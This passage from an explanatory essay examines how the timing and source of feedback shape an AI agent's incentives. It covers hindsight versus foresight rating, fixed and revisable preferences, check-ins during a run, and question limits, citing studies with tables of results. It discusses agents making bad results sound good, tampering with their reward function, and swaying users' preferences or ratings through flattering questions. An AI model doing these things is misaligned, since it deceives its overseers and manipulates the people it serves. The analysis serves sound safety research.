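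Hindsight feedback addresses the risk that an agent will make a bad result sound good, while foresight addresses the risk that it will get a good-looking result by means the judge would not have approved. If a developer already gives one rating to a whole run, training can reward multi-step plans within that run. Waiting for real consequences before rating means training can also reward plans that pay off after the run ends, but it removes much of the reward for a persuasive report. This tradeoff is better when the evidence comes from something the agent can't alter, such as the company's bank records.

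### Rating by earlier preferences

If Elena writes her criteria before the agent's first message, nothing the agent says during the week can change them. Rohin Shah describes a similar idea, in which agents have no incentive to tamper with their reward function if they evaluate their plans using the current function, not the one that would exist after tampering.

Carroll and colleagues show that fixed preferences create other problems. In their example, Charlie uses a therapy chatbot trained on his present preferences. If he endorses unhealthy thought patterns, the chatbot may encourage them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. Asking him again later may not help, because by then the chatbot may have reinforced the preferences he reports.

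A fixed standard can also reward changing the person. In another of their examples, Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. The best policy by his original standard is to encourage him to become a poet and keep him one, even though every further step is worth −10 by his new standard.

If Elena records her preferences on Monday and replaces them before the next job, they are much less likely to trap her than preferences built into a chatbot for years. But a prototype on Wednesday might show that the menu she asked for confuses customers, and an agent rated strictly by Monday's criteria would lose points for fixing it. If she can revise the criteria, the agent again has an incentive to influence her, now by swaying how she revises them.

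Carroll and colleagues consider rating each action by the preferences the person would have had at that point without the system. This allows for natural changes of mind but gives no credit for helping someone reach better preferences than they would have alone. They also propose accepting a policy only if every version of the person would prefer it to the system doing nothing. Under that rule, the system could only do nothing in Bob's case. For Elena, a modest compromise would be to try the prototype herself and revise her criteria before reading the agent's recommendation.

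### Check-ins during the run

Asking the user questions during a run can prevent hours of work in the wrong direction. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, tested a system that helps people without technical expertise specify a website. It divides the project into a tree of small decisions. For each one, users can choose or rank options, or say that they don't care or don't know. The system updates the remaining questions after each answer and writes a requirements document at the end.

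The researchers used 37 projects and simulated users to measure what share of the user's requirements the document met. The table compares the system with ordinary conversation and with coding tools that asked no questions.

| Model that wrote the document | No questions | Ordinary conversation | Tree of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.1% | 50.3% | 67.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.7% | 56.5% | 61.8% |
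| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.4% | 35.9% | 55.4% |

The largest gain over ordinary conversation was 54%, with Gemini, which gained 19% over asking no questions. For two of the three models, ordinary conversation did worse than asking no questions, so how an agent asks matters as well as whether it asks.

Zhou and colleagues fixed each simulated user's requirements in advance, so their system couldn't raise its score by changing what the user wanted. They also report that user feedback during the interaction can be used to train the system. But a developer who trained on users' satisfaction with the questions could end up rewarding the system for asking pleasant questions or for offering options that made its preferred plan look best.

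People are susceptible to this kind of influence. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reviews evidence that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own view. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a study in which a writing chatbot shifted both the opinions people expressed in their texts and the opinions they held. An agent that recommends a design before asking Elena to choose could have a similar effect.

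Developers can limit an agent's opportunities to influence users while keeping most of the benefit of its questions. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) allowed agents one to three questions per task in four areas of customer service. Across eight models, the agents kept 86–94% of the reward they earned with unlimited questions, while the demand on users' attention fell by 36–73%. The study measured users' effort, not the agents' influence on them, but an agent that asks fewer questions has fewer chances to build up goodwill.

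Another option is to have a program, or a person who didn't answer the agent's questions, do the rating. *SpeakRL* (2025) trains agents to ask for clarification using rewards that can be checked automatically, and reports more successful tasks and shorter conversations. Charming the user increases such a reward only if it changes the result of the check.

Users can also interrupt the agent themselves, so the agent doesn't choose the moment or the question. This protects them only if the agent acts on the correction. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested agents on websites where earlier clicks had lasting effects, and found that even powerful models struggled to handle interruptions effectively and efficiently.
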